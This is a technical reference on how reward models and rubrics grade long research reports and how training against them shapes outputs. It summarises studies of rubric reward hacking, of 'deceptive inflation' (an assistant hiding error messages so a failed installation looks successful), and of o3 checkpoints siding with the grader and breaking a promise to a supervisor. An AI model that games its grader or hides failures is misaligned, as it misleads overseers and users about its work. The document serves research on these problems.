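Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap, measured in spreads, into a probability. Developers train the model on ordinary comparisons, as they do for Bradley-Terry. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every answer's range has the same fixed shape and width.

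The next step is to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average squared spread}}$$

A value near 1 means that the answers explain nearly everything, while a low value points to hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on chat answers. Annotators had judged half the pairs in their dataset for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The prompts in the two halves differed so much that a reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. With the mean-and-spread version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but 0.53 for the mixture. The ten-level version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions show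 a clear drop, but 0.53 was the result for the mixture in one and for harmlessness alone in the other, so a developer needs a comparison from the same version to interpret the number.

They then used the spreads to make the reward model more cautious. An answer has only a 1% chance of falling below its cautious score, so a wide spread lowers the cautious score. They collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

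| Reward model trained on the mixture | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, using the cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ten-level version with the cautious score cut the failures from 47 pairs to 25. The improvement came from the cautious score, because both versions did worse than the standard model when scored by their means.

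Cautious scoring makes sense when the worst case is a harmful answer, but it suits research reports less well. In the four-report example, a wide spread for the memo and the primer would correctly show that requesters disagree about them. Cautious scoring would favor the survey, even if it was worth only 2 to everyone and the memo was worth 10 to most. For reports, the spread is more useful as a warning that graders need to know who sent the request.

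Fang and colleagues later tried to make the spreads more accurate. They note that multiplying every mean and spread by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the size of a spread. They add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar for quality and one for a high bar. In theory, the chances of clearing the two bars determine both the mean and the spread. The method beat the alternatives they tried on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In those tests, the labels came from other reward models or LLM judges, which for a heat-pump report would have no more information about the requester than the original graders had.

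*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows a distribution of scores with several peaks, which would suit a report that is excellent for engineers and useless for journalists. On HelpSteer2, the model predicted several peaks more often for answers that people disagreed about more strongly.

The original method also has trouble with near-copies, because it treats two answers' scores as independent draws. If requesters disagree about how good a memo is, both the memo and a slightly weaker version of it should have a wide spread of scores. But everyone prefers the better version, and the method can't predict that from two wide, independent spreads.

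Distributional learning doesn't need a record of context, but it does need data in which people with different contexts judged the same or similar answers. It can't detect a guess about the requester's needs that all the graders share. Even when it finds disagreement, it can't identify which requester wants which report.

### Giving the reward model the context

The alternative is to add the context $z$ to the reward model's input:

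$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2 \mid x, z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, z, y_1) - r(x, z, y_2))}}$$

Training works as before, except that each comparison comes with a description of the context in which it holds. The same report can then score high for the engineer and low for the journalist. To use the reward model, someone has to supply the context or another model has to infer it.

Pitis and colleagues show that this splits the possible error into two parts. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in benefit between two answers in context $c$, $\hat{\Delta}_c$ the model's estimate of it, and $\hat{c}$ the context that the model assumes. Then

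$$|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

The first part is the error the model would make with the right context, and the second is the effect of assuming the wrong one. In the earlier example of a grade, the tables beat the explainer by 4 points for the engineer and lost by 2 for the journalist. If the requester is the engineer, a model given that context that estimates the lead as 3 points is off by 1 and still picks the tables. A model that scores perfectly for the journalist instead is off by 6 and picks the explainer.

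To reduce the first part, Pitis and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples, many of them from their collection of paired contexts that reverse the preferred answer. Accuracy on new prompts rose from 87% to 98% when the context was a one-sentence criterion, and from 75% to 96% when it was a description of the user's situation. GPT-4 had written these examples and made the right answers fairly obvious. On a dataset built by other researchers, which is a fairer test, accuracy rose from 68% to 79%.

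Reducing the second part was harder. On 1,000 real choices from Chatbot Arena, the new model agreed with the user 77.2% of the time without context and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the two answers. When GPT-4 also knew which answer the user had chosen, its context raised agreement to 90.9%. That context can reveal the user's choice, so 90.9% overstates what a good description could achieve, but the contrast suggests that guessing the context adds little. This is a reason to ask the requester for context when grading long reports.

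A reward model can also receive the context and ignore it. Pitis and colleagues told several models to give higher ratings to bad answers. On the Chatbot Arena pairs, the original reward model still favoured the users' preferred answer 65% of the time. The further training lowered this only to 52%, whereas a model that followed the instruction would have been well below half.

Newer reward models often take a person's past choices as context, so nobody has to describe what the person wants. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested such models by swapping the labels on the past choices, so that every chosen answer appeared as rejected. The swapped labels describe someone with the opposite preferences, yet 86% of previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the past examples, since their accuracy on training data was far higher with them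 than without. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models picked up on cues such as what the person had asked about.

Their remedy is a small, temporary change to the model's weights for each person. Each past choice adjusts the weights so that answers like the chosen one score higher and those like the rejected one score lower. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best existing methods. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) combines the two remedies by using example choices as context and predicting a range of probabilities for the next choice. It assumes that all the examples reflect the same criterion, which would be false for an engineer who wants field data for a subsidy rule and a simple overview for a talk.

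A reward model conditioned on the requester's context needs comparisons from graders who saw that context and took it into account. Developers can't fix old data by adding the context afterward, because the graders' verdicts depended on their own guesses about what the requester needed. The added details would predict those verdicts poorly, so the model would learn to ignore them. The data also needs to include the same request in different contexts, with different reports winning.

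If nobody recorded the context, developers can look for groups of graders who choose alike, but isolated comparisons aren't enough. If 55% of graders prefer A to B and 55% prefer C to B, developers can't tell whether those are the same people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that separating the groups requires rankings of at least three answers. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons from each person can be enough under mild conditions. Either way, developers need to know which verdicts came from the same person. Hwang and colleagues had experts rank three reports at a time, so some report data has the right form. When graders are guessing what the requester needed, though, the groups will reflect those guesses rather than the needs of real requesters.

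All of these results come from chat answers or simulations, and comparisons of long reports would cost much more to collect. At the speed and pay of Hwang and colleagues' experts, 34,000 of them would take about 9,000 hours and cost about $280,000. Invented contexts and model-written verdicts would be cheaper, but a reward model trained on them would learn another model's predictions of what requesters want.

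## How training against such graders changes the reports

Developers use the scores from rubrics and reward models to train the model that writes the reports, known as the policy. Over many training steps, the policy learns to write whatever kind of report scores highest.

### The training loop

At each step, the policy researches the same request several times and writes a separate report each time. A grader scores the reports, and the training algorithm compares each score $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

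$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training then makes the searches and wording behind a report with a positive $A_i$ more likely, and those behind a report with a negative $A_i$ less likely. This is the core of GRPO, a popular algorithm. Only score differences within the group affect training. If every heat-pump report in the group relies on laboratory ratings, they all fail a criterion requiring field measurements, and the policy learns nothing from that criterion.

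In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an open research model with 8 billion parameters. For most requests, they ran a web search and had GPT-4.1 write initial criteria from the results. During training, GPT-4.1 also read the research model's latest reports and added criteria for strengths and faults that the existing ones missed. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each report on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weighted scores made up the main part of the reward. GPT-4.1-mini received only the question, the report and the criterion, and was told to "judge only the specified aspect(s)". More than half of the roughly 9,000 training requests came from real users, but GPT-4.1-mini received no information about those users.

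Shao and colleagues recognise that long-form questions are often underspecified, which is one reason they keep revising the criteria. But GPT-4.1 can only use the question, the search results and the reports. These might show that one heat-pump report has field measurements and another doesn't, but not that the requester is setting a subsidy.

StepFun's system, described in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*, uses PPO, a related algorithm. StepFun's judge may get a little context indirectly, because some of its criteria cover requirements that the request leaves implicit. The same model invented these criteria and the hidden task summary. Another model checks that the summary, criteria and request match, and StepFun discards examples that fail. This check keeps the rewards fair, but it probably also removes requirements that only a particular requester would have.

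### What pays when the grader doesn't know who asked

Suppose the grader's score is the report's average fit to the requesters the grader imagines. (A reward model trained on comparisons counts wins instead, but it also blends requesters into one score.) The policy is deciding whether to include a passage. A share $q$ of the imagined requesters need it, and it is worth $v$ points to each of them. Each of the others loses $d$ points because they have to read past it. Including the passage changes the average by

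$$qv - (1-q)d$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is greater than $d/(v+d)$. If three pages on how a heat pump works are worth 3 points to the journalist and cost the engineer 1, the policy should include them whenever more than a quarter of imagined requesters are newcomers. With 45% newcomers, the pages add 0.8 points on average, although they make the report worse for the engineer. If graders tend to imagine newcomers, the policy gains even more by explaining the basics.

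Many rubrics strengthen this effect by giving points for useful material without deducting any for material the reader didn't need. This sets $d$ to zero, so adding anything that an imagined requester might want raises the expected score. The policy learns to cover every reading of the request, and its reports get longer.

The same averaging can discourage a firm conclusion. Suppose "standard heat pumps are good enough" is right for the 55% of requesters who have mild winters and wrong for the rest. A correct verdict earns 4 points, an incorrect one loses 4, and a vague "it depends on local conditions" earns 1 for every requester. The firm verdict averages 0.4 points, so the vague answer scores higher. A firm verdict would score higher only if it were right for more than 62.5% of imagined requesters. A rubric could prevent this by requiring a conditional verdict, such as one recommendation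 for winters above −15 °C and another for colder ones.

A policy that can't find out who asked should often cover more than one reading of the request, as a careful person would. This habit becomes harmful when graders assume the wrong mix of requesters, when the score doesn't count extra material against the report, or when the policy has information about the requester that the grader lacks.

### Why tailoring and asking earn nothing

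Suppose only the policy knows who asked for the heat-pump report. In the earlier example, the tables are worth 9 points to an engineer and 6 to a journalist, while the explainer is worth 5 and 8. If 55% of requesters are engineers, a grader who doesn't know who asked gives the tables 7.65 and the explainer 6.35 every time.

| What the policy does | Average score if the grader knows who asked | Average score if the grader doesn't |
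|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone the tables | 7.65 | 7.65 |
| Sends each requester the report that suits them | 8.55 | 7.07 |

Tailoring raises the score by 0.90 when the grader knows the context and lowers it by 0.58 when the grader doesn't. Whatever the exact numbers, if a report gets the same score no matter who asked for it, giving requesters different reports can't produce a higher average score than giving everyone the highest-scoring one.

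Training against such graders also discourages clarifying questions. The user's answer is useful only if it changes the report, and that change can't raise the best available score, so any delay or penalty for asking makes the question a net loss. In DR Tulu, the policy can think, search, answer or cite, but has no separate way to ask the user anything. It could put a question in its final answer, but the judge would grade the question as if it were a report.

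A report can tell the grader who requested it. A sentence such as "This report is for an agency setting a subsidy" might persuade the grader to judge the report's tables by that agency's needs. But if the grader can't check the claim, the model being trained could learn to invent a requester whose needs its report happens to meet.

### What rubric training does to answers

The best supported of these predictions is that training makes reports cover more material. Shao and colleagues found that training made long answers more comprehensive and detailed, and the average score on four long-form benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6. These benchmarks don't show whether the added material helped the people who asked, because their judges also mostly apply written criteria. The policies with the highest training rewards didn't always do best on the benchmarks, and Shao and colleagues suspect that some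 had adapted to the training judge's preferences.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested whether higher rubric scores meant better medical and science answers. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the developers wanted. The researchers trained a small model, then had three leading models compare its medical answers with those it gave before training. These judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training on 78.4% when they didn't.

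Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The answers became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the criteria are a likely cause, because 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something and only 8.6% concerned errors or things to avoid. This is close to the case where $d$ is zero, though the evidence is correlational.

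Those results came from a run with a fairly accurate training judge. With a weaker judge, the policy also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. By the end of the medical run, all three leading models rejected 65% of the credit that the weaker judge had newly awarded, up from 39% at the start. A better judge makes fewer such mistakes, but it can't add requirements that are missing from the rubric.

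*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up scores across criteria, because a model can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. Its main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and used an LLM judge to score the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

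| How training scored the answers | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Each criterion separately, then added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only for meeting a whole group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a fault that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

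Training on the sum of the criteria scores raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half and made the answers four times as long. Shortening the answers barely helped. Combining the scores differently recovered some of the lost appropriateness, but no version returned it to the untrained model's level. Appropriateness fell less in science and general dialogue than in medicine, and it rose in writing tasks.

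The task closest to a research report was ResearchQA, which asks scholarly questions. Adding up the criteria worked slightly better there than the rewritten groups (62.9 against 61.1), which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes to breadth being the benchmark's goal. A benchmark that rewards breadth can't show whether a report has become too broad for the person who asked.

Grouping criteria also requires knowing which ones matter most. Under the rubric from the start of this reference, a heat-pump report with no field measurements can still earn half the available points by covering running costs and explaining the technology. That report doesn't meet the engineer's needs but may meet the journalist's, so a developer who doesn't know who asked can't tell whether field measurements should be essential.

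### Length is mostly a by-product

The policy may be learning to cover more criteria rather than to write more words. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared short answers from two families of models, one averaging about 230 characters and the other about 520. Their average scores were almost the same, 0.875 and 0.868. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but apparently because they met more criteria.

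Other ways of training can limit the growth in length. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) used rubrics that value clarity and conciseness to label pairs of chat answers, then trained a model on the labels. On one benchmark, correcting for style, including length, raised this model's win rate by 2.8 percentage points and lowered that of a model trained with a standard reward model by 4.8 points. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates each test item's difficulty and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Averaged over datasets, the median answer was 10.6% to 47.9% shorter than with the standard rubric reward, depending on the model.

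But shorter reports don't necessarily suit the requester better. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) scores necessity on a separate scale, where an answer gets the top mark only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it. Which parts are necessary depends on the reader, since only the journalist needs the three pages on how heat pumps work, so a grader needs the requester's context to judge necessity too.

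### Commitment, basics and clarifying questions

The evidence on whether training makes reports less decisive is indirect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's medical answers and measured how the summed reward changed. Naming another relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing changed it. After training, the model sometimes buried the decision, and in one example the advice to call emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters. These results show that such a reward does little to encourage the model to state a decision clearly, but they don't show that research reports become more hedged.

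These studies also don't show whether the extra text explains basics, since an answer can score higher on completeness by defining more terms or by reporting more findings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained and tested only single replies and leaves conversations with clarifying questions to future work. The claim that tailoring and asking aren't rewarded therefore rests on the arithmetic. A direct test would train one policy with a grader that sees the requester's context and another with a grader that doesn't, then compare how often each tailors its reports or asks a question.

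### When graders see only part of the work

Graders can also lack information about how the system produced the report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied training by human feedback when the evaluator sees only part of what the AI did. Let $s$ be everything that happened and $o$ the part that the evaluator sees. The evaluator gives each possibility $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid o)$, so the work appears to be worth

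$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\,G(s')$$

where $G$ is its true value. Standard training then maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

Lang and colleagues prove that whenever the policy that looks best to the evaluator isn't truly optimal, it shows at least one of two failures. In one, which they call deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than a truly optimal one, and the evaluator overestimates it by more than the optimal one. Their example is a software assistant that hides error messages so that a failed installation looks successful.

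The other is overjustification, in which the evaluator underestimates the policy by less, but the work is worse than it could have been. For example, an assistant might print a long log to prove that an installation succeeded, even though the user would rather not see it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work instead of planning the next steps.

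The policy that training selects looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse, so the difference between its apparent and true value must be larger than the best policy's. This requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

The search history could be the hidden part of a research report. A policy might leave out a failed search for contrary evidence, which would be inflation. It might also add pages about its search methods to reassure the grader, which would be overjustification if the requester had no use for them.

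The theory is about hidden facts in general, and its equation also works when the hidden fact is who requested the report. The grader reads the report, guesses who might have requested it, and scores how well it fits those possible requesters on average. Lang and colleagues assume that the policy has access to the full situation, so their theory most closely matches a system that is given the requester's background when its grader isn't.

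Suppose the requester is the engineer and the grader assumes a journalist. The grader gives the explainer 8 points when it is worth 5, and gives the tables 6 when they are worth 9, so training favours the explainer. Moving from the tables to the explainer raises overestimation from 0 to 3 and lowers underestimation from 3 to 0, while the true value drops by 4. This meets the formal definitions of both failures, yet the policy hasn't concealed anything or put effort into justifying itself. The names of these failures fit better when the hidden facts are about the work than when they are about the requester.

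This difference affects the remedy. Giving graders the search history could expose a concealed failure, but they still wouldn't know that the agency has to plan for −25 °C nights. Lang and colleagues also suggest modelling the evaluator's beliefs and correcting for them, which produced the best policy in three of four simple simulations, once by luck. For research reports, knowing that graders imagine 80% of requesters are newcomers would explain their average score, but it wouldn't separate a report's value to newcomers from its value to experts. Lang and colleagues' theory assumes a single evaluator with fixed values, so it doesn't cover differences in taste between graders.

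### Learning to side with the grader

A policy could learn all these habits because they raise its score, without representing the grader at all. It could also learn a more general strategy of inferring what the grader rewards and producing that. These two outcomes are hard to tell apart in training because both lead to the same reports.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a single reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If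 both copies wrote in the style they had been taught the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

The method had to teach the preferences as opposites because in earlier attempts, when documents described only one party's preference, models often assumed that others shared it. A model that adopted the grader's preferred style could therefore have been trying to please users. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party.

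Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others.

Another experiment tested whether the model would follow the grader or OpenAI's leadership when it believed they disagreed about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. When a late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it believed the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

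A grader that scores research reports without the user's context will regularly reward something other than what the user needs. Suppose the engineer tells the system about the subsidy and her rule on field measurements. A policy that has learned to help her will use those facts, but one that has learned to maximize its grader's score may still write a broad survey, because broad surveys scored well in training. More training with the same grader wouldn't correct this, since the grader would keep scoring the survey higher.

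The experiment doesn't show that any research system behaves this way. It used mostly short coding tasks and a single training run, and the versions of o3 hadn't had the safety training that might have changed their behaviour. It also measured the grader's influence only relative to the other parties in the test, so something else could have influenced the models more. Most importantly, Højmark and colleagues taught the models explicitly what the grader wanted. A report writer would have to infer from its rewards that graders prefer broad surveys, and they didn't test whether a model makes that inference.

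## Rubrics that depend on who asked

An LLM judge may reward broad surveys because its rubric describes a good answer for readers in general. The same judge would reward different reports if its rubric were written for the person who asked. Whether those reports would meet the requester's needs depends on who writes the rubric items and how much they know about the requester.

### The same report under two rubrics

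As in the earlier heat-pump rubric, the score is the total weight of the items that apply to the report, divided by the total of the positive weights. Sharma and colleagues also count half of an item's weight when a report partly meets it. Because faults carry negative weights, a report can score below zero if its faults outweigh its merits.

A longer version of the heat-pump explainer might also cover cost, climate and policy and cite its sources, but still get its efficiency figures from manufacturers. A general rubric might award 3 points for explaining the technology, 4 for covering cost, climate and policy, and 3 for citing sources. The engineer's rubric would award 5 for field-measured efficiency in severe cold, 3 for comparing possible subsidy thresholds and 2 for citing sources, and deduct 4 for relying on manufacturers' figures. The table compares this explainer with the tables of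 field measurements, assuming those tables cite their studies but don't discuss cost, policy or thresholds.

| Report | General rubric | Engineer's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Longer explainer | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 out of 10 | 0 + 0 + 2 − 4 = −2 out of 10 |
| Tables of field measurements | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 out of 10 | 5 + 0 + 2 − 0 = 7 out of 10 |

(The tables get half credit for the general rubric's second item because they cover only climate.)

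The two rubrics rank the reports in opposite orders, even though the judge made no mistakes. A judge usually can't correct for an item missing from the rubric. Lv and colleagues, for example, instruct their judge not to add its own criteria.

*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, recommends testing three things separately: whether a rubric measures the right performance, whether the judge applies it correctly, and whether the final grades improve. The recommendation is meant for model-written rubrics but suits any rubric. In the heat-pump example, testing only how accurately the judge applies the items would not reveal any problem with the general rubric.

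### Experts who write for an imagined reader

Three people worked on each task in *ResearchRubrics*. The first drafted a prompt and its criteria, the second reviewed and revised them with the first, and the third made any last adjustments. No model suggested criteria. The work took more than 2,800 hours and produced 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts, or about 26 per prompt. Criteria with weights of 4 or 5 are mandatory, and those with smaller weights are optional.

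When Sharma and colleagues tested deep research products in 2025, Google's scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without half credit, the scores fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. Missed implicit requirements and poor synthesis of sources together made up 45% to 50% of the failures.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the systems are bad at inferring what a request leaves unstated. That is probably part of the explanation, but a system can also fail an implicit item by choosing a sensible reading that the rubric writers didn't expect. One of the paper's examples of a highly underspecified request comes from someone who wants to move into a career with strong growth and asks what to consider. Sharma and colleagues note that the system has to clarify the person's criteria, but every prompt in the benchmark is a single message, so the system can't get an answer. The rubric writers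 have to decide whether the cost of retraining matters, for example, and it matters more to a 50-year-old with a mortgage than to a recent graduate. Most of the missed implicit items were optional, and requesters probably differ most on those.

To validate the scoring, Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of three LLM judges with those of nine people who graded 303 reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each verdict and equals 1 when the verdicts match perfectly. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 when the judges chose between met and unmet, and from 0.53 to 0.57 when half credit was also possible. Some of that drop is expected because agreeing on three options is harder than agreeing on two. The comparison tests how judges apply the rubric items, but no requester checked whether they were the right items.

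### Expert guidance for each task

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 101 items, derived from 80 reporting standards in 20 fields, to grade every report. An LLM judge scores the report from 1 to 10 on each item. To adapt the evaluation to each of the 50 tasks, *DEER* adds a page of expert guidance that lists what an adequate report should contain, in statements the judge can check. One expert in the field wrote the guidance and another reviewed it.

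Han and colleagues then tested how much each part of the method helped. Two experts rated each of 45 reports, and five LLM judges rated the same reports with more and more help. The table shows the judges' average agreement with the experts, and how consistent the judges were with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| What the judges used | Same preference as the experts | Correlation with the experts' scores | Consistency between judges |
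|---|---|---|---|
| One overall judgement | 68% | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Adding broad dimensions of quality | 77% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Adding the 101 items | 76% | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Adding the expert guidance | 84% | 0.73 | 0.55 |

More than half of the 16-point rise in pairwise agreement came from the broad dimensions. Splitting them into 101 items added nothing, but the guidance then added 8 points. Detailed items seem to help little unless the judge is also told what they mean for the task. The experts agreed with each other on 79% of pairs, but their scores correlated at 0.81, so the judges did not fully match them.

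The guidance mainly makes up for missing expertise, and a heat-pump specialist who wrote it still wouldn't know about the subsidy. Han and colleagues matched their topics to 5,842 real queries, but took the tasks from *Humanity's Last Exam*, which contains very difficult questions with known answers. An expert rewrote each question as a request for a report and then wrote the guidance for it. This expert knew exactly what the request meant, as a requester would, but didn't need the report for anything.

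Han and colleagues found that deep research systems scored particularly low on defining a report's scope, which includes stating its assumptions. A general rubric can reward stating assumptions even when the grader knows nothing about the requester. If a heat-pump report states that it assumes mild winters, the engineer can see that its recommendation doesn't apply to her region.

### Criteria generated from a profile

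Liang and colleagues have a language model write a new rubric for each pair of task and requester profile. The model first divides the total weight among four dimensions: how well the report serves the user's goals, how well its content suits their knowledge and interests, how well its presentation suits them, and how practical it is. It then writes weighted criteria for each dimension. A separate model reads the task, the profile and the report and scores each criterion from 0 to 10. The personalisation score is

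$$S_P = \sum_d w_d \sum_{c \in d} w_c s_c$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of dimension $d$, and $w_c$ and $s_c$ are the weight and score of criterion $c$. The dimension weights add up to 1, and so do the criterion weights within each dimension. If the model gives the engineer's goals a weight of 0.4 and field measurements half of that, a report without any field measurements can lose 2 points out of 10.

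This benchmark involves real people more than *ResearchRubrics* or *DEER* does. The volunteers behind its profiles also chose which tasks were relevant to them. But experts such as travel bloggers and financial advisers helped write those tasks, so the volunteers weren't asking their own questions.

The profiles also omit the person's reason for wanting the report, which is the most important part of the context. The form covers the volunteer's occupation, pets, daily routine, favourite apps, diet, health, debts and appetite for risk, among other things, but has no field for the report's purpose. The model is told to work out the user's implicit needs, so it has to guess the purpose. It might infer from the engineer's occupation that she wants technical detail, but it would have no way to find out about the subsidy.

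All ten systems that Liang and colleagues tested got higher personalisation scores when they received the profile, by 0.27 to 1.00 points out of 10, so the criteria do respond to something in it. But the system and the model that wrote the criteria had read the same profile, so both could have made the same wrong guess about what the person needed. Each task has five volunteers, so an evaluator could score a report written for one volunteer against the criteria for another. If the score barely fell, the criteria would be rewarding personal touches regardless of whom they were for.

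Liang and colleagues had people score reports from two systems for only 15 requests, using the generated criteria. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with them only 43% of the time about which report did better on a criterion. This isn't necessarily worse than flipping a coin, because it counted as a disagreement when only one side called a tie, but it gives little reason to trust the scores. Because the people used the same criteria as the judge, even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the criteria suited the volunteers. Asking the volunteers which criteria mattered to them would have tested that directly.

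### Items from the asker's own explanation

People who post on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, write a short question as the title and usually explain it underneath. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) turned these explanations into rubrics. Its test questions average 10 to 13 words and the explanations 145 to 169, so the heat-pump request is about as long as a typical question.

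Salemi and Zamani first had a model remove factual questions whose answers would be the same for everyone. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then read the asker's explanation of each remaining question and listed what the asker wanted an answer to address, with supporting evidence from the text. The researchers dropped questions whose explanations didn't make this clear. The 2,830 test questions that remained have about five listed items each. The model being tested sees the question's title and the asker's earlier posts, but not the explanation. An LLM judge then scores the answer from 0 to 2 on each item.

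Salemi and Zamani's tests of the rubrics were more direct than those in the other benchmarks. Two annotators checked the rubric items for 100 questions against the askers' explanations and gave the items an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. For another 100 questions, annotators read the explanation and chose the better of two answers. A judge scoring item by item agreed with the annotators 73% of the time, compared with 58% when it read the whole explanation and gave a single score. The judge had the asker's context both times, so giving a judge the context doesn't ensure that it uses it well. Splitting the context into items seems to help, unlike the split into 101 general items in *DEER*, perhaps because these items come from one person's needs.

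The requesters in *LaMP-QA* are real people who, for their own reasons, wrote down what they wanted, but they didn't grade the answers. The 73% measures agreement with strangers who had read the requester's explanation. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that the requester would be the most reliable judge, and that requesters may leave out things they want or not yet know what they want.

The scoring itself loses some of the context. Every item has the same weight and there are no penalties. If the engineer's three positive items went into a rubric like this, the longer explainer would score 1 out of 3 for citing its sources, where her own rubric gives it a negative score. It would also lose nothing for the pages she doesn't need. (*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses these items to train models, which could pass the same gaps on to the answers.)

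*LaMP-QA* covers arts, lifestyle and society, and its answers are much shorter than research reports. It also leaves out everyone who explained too little, which may include many of the people whose needs are hardest to guess. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instead has GPT-5-mini invent 50 people and four research tasks for each. These tasks come with a detailed background, but because the people are invented, they can't be asked whether a report was useful.

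### Standards that never become items

The engineer's rule about field measurements would make a good rubric item, because a judge can easily check whether the figures come from occupied homes. The general rubric lacks it only because the rubric's author didn't know about it.

Other standards are hard to turn into items even when the rubric's author knows about them. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* limits each item to a single requirement with objective criteria. *LifeSearch* tells its experts to favour objective items and to put unavoidable subjective preferences in optional ones. About 40% of its 4,014 items name a particular number, event or document. These rules make grading more consistent, but they leave less room for standards that depend on judgement.

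Suppose the engineer needs evidence that would survive a legal challenge from a manufacturer whose pumps don't qualify for the subsidy. A rubric author might replace this requirement with "gives the sample size of each study", which is easy to check. A report could then earn full marks by giving precise sample sizes from studies of the wrong climate. The author could add an item on climate, but the agency's lawyers might think of another weakness the author had missed.

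Weights have the same problem as items. The experts for *LifeSearch* weight each item by how important it is for fulfilling the user's request. Without the user, they have to judge that importance themselves. Two rubric writers could write identical items for the heat-pump request and still rank the reports differently because one of them cared more about cost.

### Rubrics written by models

Models can write rubrics far more cheaply than experts can. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a typical procedure as a baseline. The model reads only the request, identifies the type of task and any constraints, outlines what a strong answer would cover, and writes four to seven questions that a judge can check. The instructions allow only constraints that the request states explicitly, so a model that followed them strictly would leave out the engineer's unstated rule even if it guessed it.

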